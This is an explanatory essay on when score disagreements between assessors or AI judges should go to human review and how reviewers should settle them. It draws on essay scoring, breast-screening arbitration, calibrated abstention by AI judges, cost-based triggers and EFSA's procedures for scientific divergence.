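METR's verdicts are also not strictly independent of Anthropic's, because METR read the company's conclusions before reaching its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, a reviewer with no other evidence can find flaws in an argument more easily than missing facts. METR's agreement is more informative where it brought its own evidence, as it did with its evaluations of Opus 4.6.

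## When should a gap go to a human reviewer?

METR can study Anthropic's risk reports closely because there are only a few a year. An authority that receives a thousand pairs of scores needs a rule for choosing which pairs a person should examine. *Escalation* means sending a case to a human reviewer because it meets a stated condition, the *trigger*. Every trigger leaves some wrong decisions unreviewed, and the choice of trigger affects which ones.

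### Four triggers

The simplest trigger for human review is a fixed gap between the scores, such as two points. A second is a pair of scores on opposite sides of a decision threshold. A third is any score above a danger level, whatever the other assessor's score. The table applies all three triggers to five pairs of scores from A and B, with 6 as the threshold for an evacuation plan and 8 as the danger level.

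| Scores | Gap of 2 or more | Opposite sides of 6 | Any score of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | Review | Review | – |
| 1 and 4 | Review | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | – | Review | – |
| 8 and 9 | – | – | Review |
| 4 and 4 | – | – | – |

If cases go to human reviewers only when two scores differ by a fixed amount, reviewers will miss small disagreements that change the decision, such as a 5 and a 6 on either side of the cutoff. They will also spend time on larger disagreements that don't change it, such as a 1 and a 4.

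Escalating only when the two scores fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold focuses the reviewer's time on gaps that affect the decision, but it misses cases in which both assessors are on the wrong side. If the plant that got 1 and 4 should have scored 7, the three-point gap was a warning sign that didn't lead to a review. This rule also sends many chance disagreements near the threshold to review. If a tank's true severity is exactly on the threshold, and each assessor is equally likely to score above or below it, their scores will fall on opposite sides half the time.

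The storage tank's original scores of 4 and 7 meet both triggers. The later scores of 5 and 6 under A's framework meet only the decision threshold, so a rule requiring a two-point gap would drop the case even though the assessors still disagreed about the wall.

A danger level suits harms that are much worse to miss than to overrate, because a high score from either assessor is enough to trigger a review. It misses dangers that both assessors underrate, and it sends reviewers many cases on which the assessors correctly agree. An authority that set the danger level at 6 would review every case in which either assessor called for an evacuation plan, and only cases that both assessors scored low would skip review.

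The fourth trigger is a *calibrated* threshold. The authority uses past reviewed cases to work out how often the decision would have been wrong at each size of gap, then sets the trigger from those error rates. The threshold can also use other measures, such as an AI judge's confidence in its verdict. It misses kinds of error that did not occur in the past cases, and the error rate for small gaps is unknown if nobody ever reviewed any.

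None of these triggers is likely to catch the error when two assessors both give a 4 to a plant that deserves an 8. If a fixed gap triggers review, an assessor who dislikes being reviewed can also learn to avoid it by scoring everything near the middle of the scale, where few colleagues' scores will be far from their own.

### Working rules in essay scoring and breast screening

Essay-scoring programmes have long used a fixed gap to decide when an essay needs another reader. For the American SAT essay, two readers each gave whole-number scores from 1 to 4 on three aspects of the writing, and a further reader stepped in if their scores differed by more than one point. Adjacent scores counted as agreement, which is sensible when a borderline essay could get a 2 from one reader and a 3 from another.

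In the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, a trained reader and a computer program both score the essay on a six-point scale. When ETS, which runs the test and developed the program, introduced it as a check on its readers, an essay went to a second human reader if the two scores differed by more than half a point. A 4 from the reader and a 4.7 from the program, for example, would trigger a second reading. The tolerance can be tighter than between two people because the program gives decimals, so only the reader's score is rounded. Neither rule would catch an essay that missed the question but got high scores from both because it was fluent.

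Breast-screening programmes use the decision threshold to determine which disagreements need further review. Two radiologists read a woman's X-rays separately, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If only one would recall her, the readings are *discordant*. Many programmes then hold a meeting or ask another reader to decide, which they call consensus or arbitration.

The second reader finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 women, the first radiologist recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second recalled another 612 and found 82 more. Detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. The other 530 women had further tests but did not have cancer, which is between six and seven false alarms for every extra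 cancer found.

Arbitration is meant to reduce those false alarms. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviewed two years of arbitration meetings at one British screening unit. The unit discussed 815 women with discordant readings, recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers. Recalling every woman either radiologist had flagged would have added 503 recalls. Any cancers among the 503 women who were not recalled would have been found only later.

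Norway's programme shows both what discordant readings contribute and what they miss. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* followed 487,118 screenings, with these results among the women recalled:

| Readings | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 10,970 | 2,327 | 21 |
| One positive, one negative | 8,810 | 697 | 8 |

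A programme that recalled women only when both radiologists agreed would have missed 697 cancers, or 23% of those that screening found. Recalls were less likely to find cancer when the radiologists disagreed, but one in 13 of those recalls still did.

Another 911 women developed *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Both radiologists had passed 735 of these women, or 81%, so a rule that sends disagreements to review could not have picked them up. Some of those cancers had probably not been visible at the time. At least one radiologist had flagged a further 117 women, but the programme decided not to recall them. Some of these cancers may also have been new, but a review can end in the wrong decision.

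A hospital in Bath, England, uses a trigger closer to a danger level. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues explain in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?* that its weekly meeting discusses proposed recalls even when both readers agree. Over 18 months the meeting considered 395 patients and decided not to recall 183. Of the 212 it did recall, 51 had cancer. The unit treats patients who already have symptoms, so these rates don't apply to screening, but they show that reviewers may overturn many alarms when the trigger includes cases where both readers agree.

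Discordant readings may also point to cancers that are especially worth finding. In *Review of the characteristics of screen detected cancers following discordant recall*, Pillai, Khan and colleagues examined 104 cancers that one British service had found after only one reader noticed them. Of these, 65 (63%) were small, compared with a national standard of 55% for all detected cancers. Small cancers are harder to see, so it makes sense that readers disagree about them.

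### Deriving the trigger from costs

The right trigger depends on what a review costs and what a wrong decision costs. Suppose a review of a chemical plant costs 2,000 and a wrong decision about an evacuation plan costs 50,000 on average. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that the decision would be wrong without a review, a review pays when

p × 50,000 > 2,000

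which means p > 4%.

The authority now needs to know how p depends on the gap. In this invented example, it handles 1,000 cases a year and knows the error rates from past reviews:

| Gap | Cases a year | Past error rate | Expected loss without review | Net gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 600 | 1% | 500 | −1,500 |
| 1 to under 2 | 250 | 3% | 1,500 | −500 |
| 2 to under 4 | 120 | 9% | 4,500 | 2,500 |
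| 4 or more | 30 | 20% | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The error rate passes 4% at a gap of 2, so the authority should escalate gaps of 2 or more. The storage tank qualifies because A scored it 4 and B scored it 7, a gap of 3, and the decision has a 9% chance of being wrong. The 150 reviews cost 300,000 a year and prevent 16.8 wrong decisions that would have cost 840,000.

Unlike the chance band, this trigger accounts for the cost of a mistake, so it can justify reviewing a gap that chance could explain or skipping one that it couldn't. If a wrong decision cost 100,000, a review would be worth its cost when the error rate exceeded 2%, and the authority should escalate gaps of 1 or more. If a wrong decision cost 20,000, the limit would be 10%, and the storage tank would no longer qualify for review.

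Assuming that reviewers are always right overstates the value of review. If reviewers get a share r of their cases wrong, a review is worthwhile only when p exceeds 4% + r. With r at 5%, the threshold is 9%, and reviewing the storage tank only just breaks even.

The past error rates are uncertain too. If each rate came from 100 reviewed cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 16% for the 9% rate and under 1% to almost 9% for the 3% rate. In that case, the authority can't be confident that gaps between 1 and 2 are safe to leave unreviewed.

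Sorting cases by gap alone also groups very different cases together. Scores of 1 and 4 are in the same row as scores of 4 and 7, although the first pair is much less likely to lead to a wrong decision about a plan. With enough past cases, the authority could calculate separate error rates for pairs on the same side of 6 and pairs on opposite sides, and review only the groups with error rates above 4%.

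### Letting an AI judge abstain

Organisations that use AI models to judge other models' outputs can calibrate the escalation trigger to the judge's confidence. The judge gives a verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. The threshold is hard to set because models tend to overestimate how often people would agree with them. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found this even in GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested.

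Their judges compare two AI answers and pick the better one, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches the choice of most human annotators. The method sets a confidence threshold as follows:

1. Choose a limit on errors, such as 15% of accepted verdicts, and a tolerated chance that the calibration will fail to keep errors within it, such as 10%.
2. Collect human verdicts on a calibration set of cases from the same source as the future ones. Most of the experiments used 500.
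3. Have the judge give a verdict and a confidence for each case. Jung and colleagues show the model a few choices made by one annotator, ask for its verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. Averaging the resulting probabilities gives a low confidence when these *simulated annotators* disagree.
4. Start with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count the errors among the verdicts above it. Calculate a cautious upper bound on the true error rate. Lower the threshold in steps for as long as the bound stays within the limit, and keep the last threshold that passed.
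5. Accept new verdicts above this threshold. Send the others to a stronger model, which has its own calibrated threshold, and leave a case unjudged if no model is confident enough.

This method differs from picking a threshold that worked in the past because step 4 uses an upper bound on the error rate. One error in 50 verdicts is an observed rate of 2%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 9%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%, an organisation needs 74 accepted calibration cases with no errors, or 117 with one.

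Jung and colleagues tested the difference on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate alone, agreement met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random trials. The full method, which used three models, met it in 90.8% of trials, consistent with its 10% tolerance for failure. It judged 56% of the cases and abstained on the rest. The models are several years old, but the procedure works with any judge.

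In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again using a separate threshold, then abstains if it is still unsure. On a set of real search questions, with an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of cases that one judge could decide from 7% to 82%. A missing fact is a form of unequal evidence, and looking it up is cheaper than paying a reviewer.

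Badshah and colleagues marked the remaining cases for human review but did not carry it out. How many there are depends strongly on the error limit. These are the shares left over by one of the better judges on two sets of questions:

| Error limit | Trivia questions | Questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 98% |
| 10% | 22% | 74% |
| 15% | 2% | 36% |
| 20% | 0% | 14% |

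An organisation that wanted fewer than 5% errors from this judge would therefore have to review almost everything itself.

### What the guarantee covers

Both methods guarantee mathematically that the error rate among accepted verdicts will stay within the limit if the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, except for the tolerated chance that the calibration set was misleading. The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group and does not apply to any particular verdict, so errors could be much more common for one kind of case than for another.

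A limit on the average error rate is a poor substitute for the cost calculation. The plant authority's 1,000 cases have an average error rate of 3.03% without any reviews, so accepting them all would satisfy a 4% limit. But 150 of those cases have error rates of 9% or 20%, and reviewing them saves 540,000 a year after paying for the reviews. An authority that wants to minimise costs has to look at the error rate of the least certain cases it accepts, not the average.

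The guarantee also depends on how the correct verdicts were determined. Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with most human annotators, who may be wrong. In the main experiments by Badshah and colleagues, another AI model marked the answers by comparing them with reference answers. When they required an exact match instead, the share of search questions that one judge could decide within a 15% error limit fell from 56% to zero. Exact matching marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently, which makes the judge look less accurate. A framework difference in marking can therefore change how many cases go to a human reviewer.

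Several changes can break the guarantee:

- **A new task, judge or source of answers.** The organisation has to calibrate again, because the old error rates may not apply. Jung and colleagues found that their method still met its targets in over 90% of trials when the answers came from models that were not in the calibration set, but a larger change could have a different result.
- **Different search results.** Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later and found that many of the pages had changed. Errors stayed within the limits, presumably because the new pages were about as useful as the old ones.
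- **Trying many thresholds.** The guarantee in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance. Searching through thousands of pairs for the best one makes it more likely that the winner was just lucky on the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. Jung and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

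### When two AI judges disagree

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) suggests that always siding with the better of two AI judges can be a poor way to settle their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller phi4-mini marked other models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. They agreed on about 80% of the answers that both had marked. Pall judged 174 disputed answers himself and sided with Gemini on 56.9% and with phi4-mini on 43.1%.

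If the two judges were equally good on disputed answers, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Gemini did better on calculations, where Pall sided with it on 44 of 68 answers, but the judges did nearly equally well on interpreting rules and on dates. An organisation that always followed Gemini would have contradicted the human verdict on 43% of the disputes. Given the plant authority's costs, that is more than ten times the error rate above which a review is worth its cost.

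A single reviewer's verdict on a disputed answer is also open to dispute. Two other people judged 62 of the disputed answers without seeing Pall's verdicts or the judges', and agreed with each other on 51 (82%). They also split almost evenly between Gemini and phi4-mini, so the even split was not just Pall's reading. Jung and colleagues similarly found that people agreed less with one another on the cases where the AI judges abstained than on the cases the judges decided. Confidence triggers therefore tend to send people the cases that people also find hard.

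### Errors that agreement hides

Pall also checked 64 answers on which the available scoring methods agreed, and rejected the shared verdict on seven (11%). Agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, but he had picked equal numbers from several categories, so 11% is not an estimate of the rejection rate for agreed answers in general.

Much larger tests confirm this. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of five to 17 AI judges that decided by majority vote, using five datasets with known answers or human preferences. They ranked the cases by how one-sided the vote was and calculated how often the majority was wrong in the half with the most agreement. They also ranked the cases with their own method, SCUR.

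| Collection | Majority wrong, all cases | Half with the most agreement | Half with the lowest SCUR risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 34.3% | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 21.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% |

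Some of the apparent errors on Chatbot Arena may be reasonable differences of taste. But the MMLU questions have an official answer key, and the panel still got almost 10% wrong in the half where the judges agreed most. An authority that escalated only disagreements would miss these errors. The judges' errors are probably correlated, in which case extra votes add little.

SCUR looks for other signs of trouble. It estimates how uncertain the panel's overall preference is, how far each judge's answer departs from what the other judges' answers would predict, and how much the verdict depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as which answer comes first. Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk score combines them:

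SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

In one LLMEval² case, four of the five judges chose an answer that the human label rejected. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gave a risk of 0.955 despite the 80% agreement. In a Chatbot Arena case, every judge chose the wrong answer, but the verdict was so sensitive to the order of the answers that the risk was 0.967.

Swapping the order of the answers takes little effort and can test any pair of AI judges. An organisation can escalate verdicts that fail this test even when the judges agree. But SCUR only ranks cases by risk. When Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong decisions with identical votes, SCUR gave the wrong one the higher risk about 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It can detect little if all the judges are stably and confidently wrong. The ranking also doesn't show how many errors remain among the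 lowest-risk cases.

The only direct way to measure the error rate among agreed cases is to have people review a random sample of them. At the plant authority, 600 cases a year have gaps under 1. Reviewing a random sample of 74 would cost 148,000 and, if the 1% error rate is right, prevent less than one wrong decision on average, so the sample is a waste of money as a way of correcting individual mistakes.

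The sample is useful for checking the 1% figure. If the authority found no errors in 74 cases, it could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%, where reviews cost more than they save. If the rate were 8%, the sample would contain about six errors on average and almost certainly at least one, so the authority would have good reason to look further. At that rate, reviewing all 600 cases would gain 1.2 million a year. The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the agreed cases that look suspicious would not give the error rate for the rest.

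### When reviewers have too much to do

Each added trigger sends more cases to review, which takes up reviewers' time and also delays the other cases in the queue. Suppose a reviewer can finish ten cases a week on average, and arrivals and review times vary at random. In the standard queueing model, a case spends an average of 1/(10 − λ) weeks in the system, where λ is the average number of arrivals per week. That average is one week with nine arrivals a week, two weeks with 9.5, and five weeks with 9.8. A trigger that adds less than one case a week can therefore delay the average decision by about a month, and people living near a dangerous plant would have no plan during that time.

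If the authority can't hire more reviewers, it should give its current reviewers the cases where review would help most. With room for only 60 reviews a year instead of 150, it would review all 30 cases with gaps of 4 or more and 30 of the 120 with gaps between 2 and 4, ideally those whose scores fall on opposite sides of 6. If it also wants to review a random sample of cases where the assessors agreed, it has to reserve places for them, because they will always look less urgent.

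Overload can also make reviews less accurate. Suppose reviewers get 2% of cases wrong when they handle only the 150 with gaps of 2 or more. They make three errors, and another 7.5 remain among the 250 unreviewed cases with gaps between 1 and 2, for a total of 10.5. If the authority sends them all 400 cases and hurrying raises their error rate to 8%, the total becomes 32. The wider trigger leads to more errors than the narrower one once the reviewers' error rate passes about 2.6%. An authority can watch for this by giving some cases to two reviewers separately and checking whether they disagree more often as the workload grows.

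## What should reviewers do with a gap they receive?

A reviewer who receives the storage tank file has to decide whether the plant needs an evacuation plan, and may also have to produce a final score. Testing agencies call this work *adjudication*, which Hill (2001) describes as systematically rereading an essay when two raters disagree.

The reviewer needs the evidence each assessor used, the definitions and weights in each framework, and the score for every item with the reasons for it. Totals can hide a disagreement. In Pennsylvania, according to Hill, raters scored each essay on five domains. If one rater scored two points higher than the other on one domain and two points lower on another, and they agreed on the rest, their totals would match and a reviewer who saw only the totals would miss the disagreement.

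### Scoring the case before seeing the scores

People who have just seen a number tend to give an answer close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A reviewer who has seen scores of 4 and 7 may find it hard to give an 8, even if the documents support one. The reviewer should therefore read the documents and definitions, score each item and write down the reasons before seeing the assessors' scores and reasons. The reviewer should then decide whether to change anything.

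The authority should keep the reviewer's scores from both stages. If the reviewer moves from 8 to 7 after reading B's reasons, the written explanation should show whether B had found a fact that the reviewer missed, because a change without a new fact may just be deference.

Blind scoring takes time, and the reviewer may overlook something that took an assessor a day to find, so the second stage is necessary. Hiding who hired each assessor also helps, because forensic experts tended to favour the side they thought they were working for. The reviewer will still guess that the assessors disagreed unless the authority mixes in a random sample of agreed cases, which it needs anyway to check its error rate.

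### Choosing a remedy

The tests for telling the causes of a gap apart also show what the reviewer should do about it:

| Cause | What the reviewer does | What happens to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Asks both assessors to score again, blind | Average the repeated scores |
| Severity | Estimates the assessors' usual difference from shared cases | Convert them to one scale and keep the originals |
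| Framework difference | Asks the authority which framework suits the decision | Score again under that framework, or report both scores separately |
| Unequal evidence | Gives each assessor the other's documents | Use the new scores |
| Substantive conflict | Investigates the disputed fact | Publish both views until there is an answer |

Conversion can make scores comparable without making them more accurate. Test agencies may need to convert scores when they reuse a question with new raters. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that the new raters rescore a sample of the old answers, and the agency uses the difference between the two groups' scores to adjust the new ones. This adjustment may change accurate scores to match less accurate ones.

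There are also several ways to convert a score, and *A Comparison of Rater Calibration Methods* (Denny, 1990) examines a variety of them. On the three leaks that both assessors scored in the earlier example, A's scores averaged 4 and B's averaged 6, so subtracting the difference turns B's 7 for the tank into a 5. But B's scores were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.73 against A's 1. Matching the spread as well as the average gives 4 + (7 − 6)/1.73 = 4.6.

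No conversion will work if the frameworks measure different things. A reviewer can't turn the severity of a software flaw into the chance that attackers will exploit it, so they should report the two numbers under separate names.

For a substantive conflict, the reviewer has to decide whether an investigation is worth its cost. Suppose the reviewer thinks A and B are equally likely to be right about the wall, and a wrong decision about the evacuation plan costs 50,000. Whatever the authority decides now, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 25,000. An engineer's calculation that cut that chance to 20% would save 15,000 on average, so it is worth commissioning if it costs less than that. The authority can require a temporary plan while it waits.

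### Turning three scores into one

An authority may still want a single final score. Testing agencies have several rules for producing one, and Elosua Oliden (2022) compared three of them. *Rater mean* averages the two original scores. *Parity* averages those two scores and the reviewer's. *Tertium quid* averages the reviewer's score with whichever original score is closer to it and drops the other. An agency can also let the reviewer's score replace both original scores.

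For the tank, the rater mean is 5.5, which is below the threshold of 6 for an evacuation plan. The results of the other rules depend on the reviewer:

| Reviewer's score | All three averaged | Reviewer and closer assessor averaged | Reviewer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.33 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.67 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

If the reviewer gives a 5 or a 7, all three rules lead to the same decision. If the reviewer gives a 6, the plant needs a plan under two of the rules but not if the authority averages all three scores. Rounding that average from 5.67 to 6 would mean the plant needs a plan after all. The authority should therefore fix both the rule and the rounding before it sees any scores, so that an official can't pick whichever combination gives the decision they prefer.

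Giving the reviewer more weight in the average wouldn't change the decision. A and B average 5.5, so if their weights are equal and above zero, the overall average will stay below the threshold of 6, even though two of the three people gave the tank at least a 6. An authority that cares mainly about the threshold could use the median, the middle of the three scores, which always leads to the same decision as a majority vote.

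Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, studied four score resolution methods that were common in a national survey of testing agencies. Some methods produced scores with higher inter-rater reliability than others, but some may have inflated it artificially. The choice of method could also change the percentage of papers that passed.

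Tertium quid shows how reliability can rise artificially. If an agency measures agreement using only the scores it keeps, the gap for the tank falls from 3 points to 1, because the agency has dropped the 4 and kept the 6 and the 7. Even a reviewer who picked a random number between 4 and 7 would leave two scores no more than 1.5 points apart.

High reliability therefore doesn't show that a method produces accurate scores. Elosua Oliden also compared the accuracy of decisions on a writing test from a professional setting and found that tertium quid performed better than the other two rules. This result is plausible if the distant score is often a mistake by a rater using the same guide as everyone else. It is a weaker reason to use tertium quid at the plant, where the distant score may come from an assessor who knows something the others don't.

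A reviewer's 6 for the tank also means little unless readers know which framework the reviewer used. Suppose the reviewer accepts the newer inventory and scores the quantity stored at 5. Under A's framework, a total of 6 then requires a 7 for people nearby, which is B's score. Under B's framework, with a 9 for emergency response, it requires only 5.3, close to A's 5. The same total could mean that the reviewer agrees with B about the wall or mostly agrees with A.

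These rules don't help when only one person has scored a case. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* gives the example of two students, Casey and Leila, whose answers are of similar quality. Casey's answer is among the 20% that two raters score. They give it a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. If Leila's only rater gave her a 0, nobody would have a reason to look again. Similarly, an authority that pays for a second assessor at only some of its plants would have no disagreement to prompt a review at the others.

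### Two agencies with no reviewer above them

A scientific disagreement between two public agencies may have no reviewer with the authority to settle it. In the European Union, Article 30 of Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 tells EFSA what to do when its opinion differs from another body's. EFSA's *Advisory Forum Recommended Good Practice* sets out the steps for a disagreement with a national agency:

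1. As soon as a substantive divergence looks likely, the heads of the units involved tell their managers. The European Commission and the country's member of EFSA's Advisory Forum also receive notice.
2. The agencies exchange missing information and data, within the limits of confidentiality.
3. Experts from both sides meet, with a senior person from each agency as co-chair. Where possible, they exchange their papers two weeks beforehand. The Commission may send an observer.
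4. The agencies write a joint document. If they still disagree, it identifies where and gives each side's justification.
5. Both agencies publish the document on their websites with their final opinions.

The steps deal with missing evidence before the experts debate, which makes their real disagreements easier to see. The two co-chairs prevent either agency from running the meeting alone. But nobody at the meeting is an independent reviewer, so the meeting can end with a clear account of the disagreement but no answer to the question.

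EFSA keeps a list of cases. The first four in EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) had these results:

| Year | Subject | Other agencies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tallow | BfR and FLI, Germany | Solved |
| 2011 | Bisphenol A | ANSES, France | Confirmed |
| 2014 | Perchlorate | ANSES, France, and BfR, Germany | Solved |
| 2014 | T2 and HT2, two toxins from moulds | ANSES, France | Solved |

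We can't tell from the word "solved" which agency changed its mind or whether the agreed answer was right. The perchlorate disagreement arose while EFSA's statement was still a draft, when an agency can change its position more easily. But the agencies also resolved two disputes over opinions EFSA had already published, and there are too few cases to show how much early contact helps.

Bisphenol A was again in dispute in 2023. EMA, the medicines agency, had objected to EFSA's draft during a public consultation that closed in February 2022. The two agencies met that November, still disagreed, and wrote a joint report. BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, has a separate joint document with EFSA. These documents did not resolve the disagreements, but outsiders can still use them. COT, a British committee on the toxicity of chemicals, cites both in its own paper and summarises where EMA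 and EFSA disagreed.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) replaced Article 30 from 1 January 2026. The main differences are:

| | Old Article 30 | New Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | EFSA must "exercise vigilance" | EFSA must take measures to monitor and identify possible divergences |
| Information to share | Scientific | Scientific or technical |
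| Disagreements covered by the duty to cooperate | Substantive divergence over scientific issues | Any divergence |
| Duty of both bodies | Cooperate either to resolve it or to write a joint document | Cooperate to resolve it, and write a joint report if they can't |
| Contents of the joint document | Disputed scientific issues and uncertainties in the data | The same, plus the reasons for the divergence, including differences of method |
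| Conflict between EU bodies over a chemical's hazard classification | No special procedure | The Commission may ask the European Chemicals Agency to propose a classification |

The old version had separate paragraphs for EU and national bodies, while the new version gives both the same duty. The agencies still have to publish their joint report, and EFSA still has to present it to the Commission if the other body is an EU agency or scientific committee. When they try to resolve a divergence, they now also have to take into account the aim of a high level of protection for health and the environment, which may favour the stricter opinion when the evidence is unclear.

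The law still sets no deadline. Paulus, in *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, proposed giving the agencies six months from when EFSA identified the source of the divergence, but the final text leaves this out. A deadline would have stopped agencies from postponing an awkward report, though six months may be too short for a new experiment.

The new classification procedure would not have settled the argument over how much bisphenol A people can safely swallow. It covers only whether a substance meets the criteria for a hazard class, not the dose at which it becomes dangerous. It also applies only to conflicts between EU bodies, so it would not cover a dispute with BfR.

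Requiring agencies to give reasons is more useful to anyone interpreting a gap, but "differences of method" could become a stock answer. EFSA and EMA had already cited their different methods and purposes in 2023, in the same report that described their disagreement about the evidence. The new Article 30 does not require agencies to say whether they would still disagree if they used the same method. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether better data would lead them to agree.

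### Repairing the scoring guide

A scoring guide may need rewriting if the same gap between assessors keeps recurring, but a single gap is a poor reason to change it. Suppose 45 of the plant authority's 150 reviews a year come from confusion over whether severity includes the delay before help arrives. At 2,000 per review, adding a sentence to the guide to clarify this could save up to 90,000 a year.

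Reviewers see only some of the problems with a guide. *When raters disagree, then what*, by Myford and Wolfe, warns that a procedure for settling large disagreements can miss other anomalous ratings. It recommends adding a *fit analysis*, which flags suspicious patterns in a set of ratings so that an expert can check them before anyone reports the final score. The analysis might flag a usually severe rater who gives one plant top marks on every item.

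In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose a way to record and repair such problems in evaluating AI systems. Experts and an AI judge score the system's outputs on several dimensions. The team may set a minimum level of agreement among the experts and leave out their scores if agreement falls below it. It can then clarify the scoring guide, retrain the experts and test the system again. Each round produces a "card" that records the settings, results and reasons for the team's choices.

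They tried this on Redo.io, a non-profit whose AI system drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing for use in California courts. Three experts scored 30 reports on nine dimensions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team concluded that the guide was ambiguous, did not treat the experts' scores as reliable, and decided the experts needed calibration before the next round.

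That conclusion may be right, but the reports may also have been too similar for the statistic to be informative. On four of the nine dimensions, the AI judge gave the same score in all 450 evaluations. Like the intraclass correlation, Krippendorff's alpha can be low when cases hardly differ, even if the raters are careful. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that poor training, differences in expertise or genuine disagreement could also cause low agreement, and that the card does not show which of these was the cause.

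The item scores were more informative than the averages. The AI judge and the experts gave the reports similar overall scores, 0.92 and 0.88, but the judge scored them 0.21 lower than the experts on how well they stated the limits of the data and 0.20 higher on each of the three dimensions about sample size. These are the parts of the guide to examine first.

To test whether a new guide has solved the problem, the plant authority should give the assessors new cases and have them score separately. If it reuses the old cases, the assessors may agree because they remember the discussion. The authority also can't compare old and new scores on any item it has redefined. For this reason, Komarla and Szymanski require each card to state which dimensions stayed the same. The authority could have both assessors rescore some older plants under the new guide to measure how much the change itself affected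 the scores.

### When agreement is the wrong target

A guide can produce agreement by removing a disagreement that should remain. For example, it could tell every assessor to assume that the walls around tanks will hold. Komarla and Szymanski note that low agreement sometimes means experts genuinely disagree about a dimension, and that reporting the spread of their scores is then more faithful than removing it through revision.

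Meetings can have the same effect. A and B might settle on 5.5 to avoid delaying the decision, even though neither has changed their mind. A later reader would take the shared score as evidence that two experts agreed.

The authority can make a single decision without requiring the assessors to agree, although there are fair reasons to want agreement. A plant owner needs to know whether to prepare a plan, and an assessor could defend any careless habit as a legitimate difference of opinion. The guide could replace the score for people nearby with three questions: how many people would the gas reach if the wall held, how many if it failed, and how likely is it to fail? All assessors would then answer the same questions, and A and B could still give different answers.

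### What to record

The authority needs a record that lets someone who wasn't involved follow the decision and disagree with it. If the reviewer scored the storage tank under A's framework and agreed with B about the people nearby, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Storage tank |
|---|---|
| Original scores | A gave 4 and B gave 7, with item scores, weights and reasons |
| Evidence | A first used an old inventory, then accepted B's newer one |
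| Scores after the exchange, A's framework | A 5, B 6 |
| Reviewer's blind score | 6, with 5 for quantity stored and 7 for people nearby |
| Reviewer's score after reading the assessors' reasons | 6, unchanged |
| Cause of the remaining gap under A's framework | Conflict over whether the wall would hold |
| Rule for the final score | Reviewer's score alone, fixed in advance |
| Decision | Evacuation plan required |
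| Dissent | A expects the wall to hold and the gas to reach 200 people, not 600 |
| When to reconsider | When an engineer has calculated how much force the wall can withstand |

The dissent should include A's reasons as well as A's score, and A should approve the wording. Otherwise the reviewer might unintentionally describe the losing view in its weakest form. Publishing the dissent with the decision, as EFSA does with its joint documents, also makes it harder for officials to present the final score as unanimous.

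Some records will contain private information or details that could help someone attack a plant. The authority can keep those parts confidential and still publish the scores, the cause of the gap and a summary of the dissent.

The authority should also keep records of cases that end without an answer. Komarla and Szymanski ask for a card for every round, including rounds after which the team decides not to release the system, so that a later team can see what has already failed. At the plant, an inconclusive water test would be worth recording for the same reason. The authority should keep the predictions made by A, B and the reviewer as well as the final 6, so that if the tank ever leaks, it can compare each prediction with what happened.
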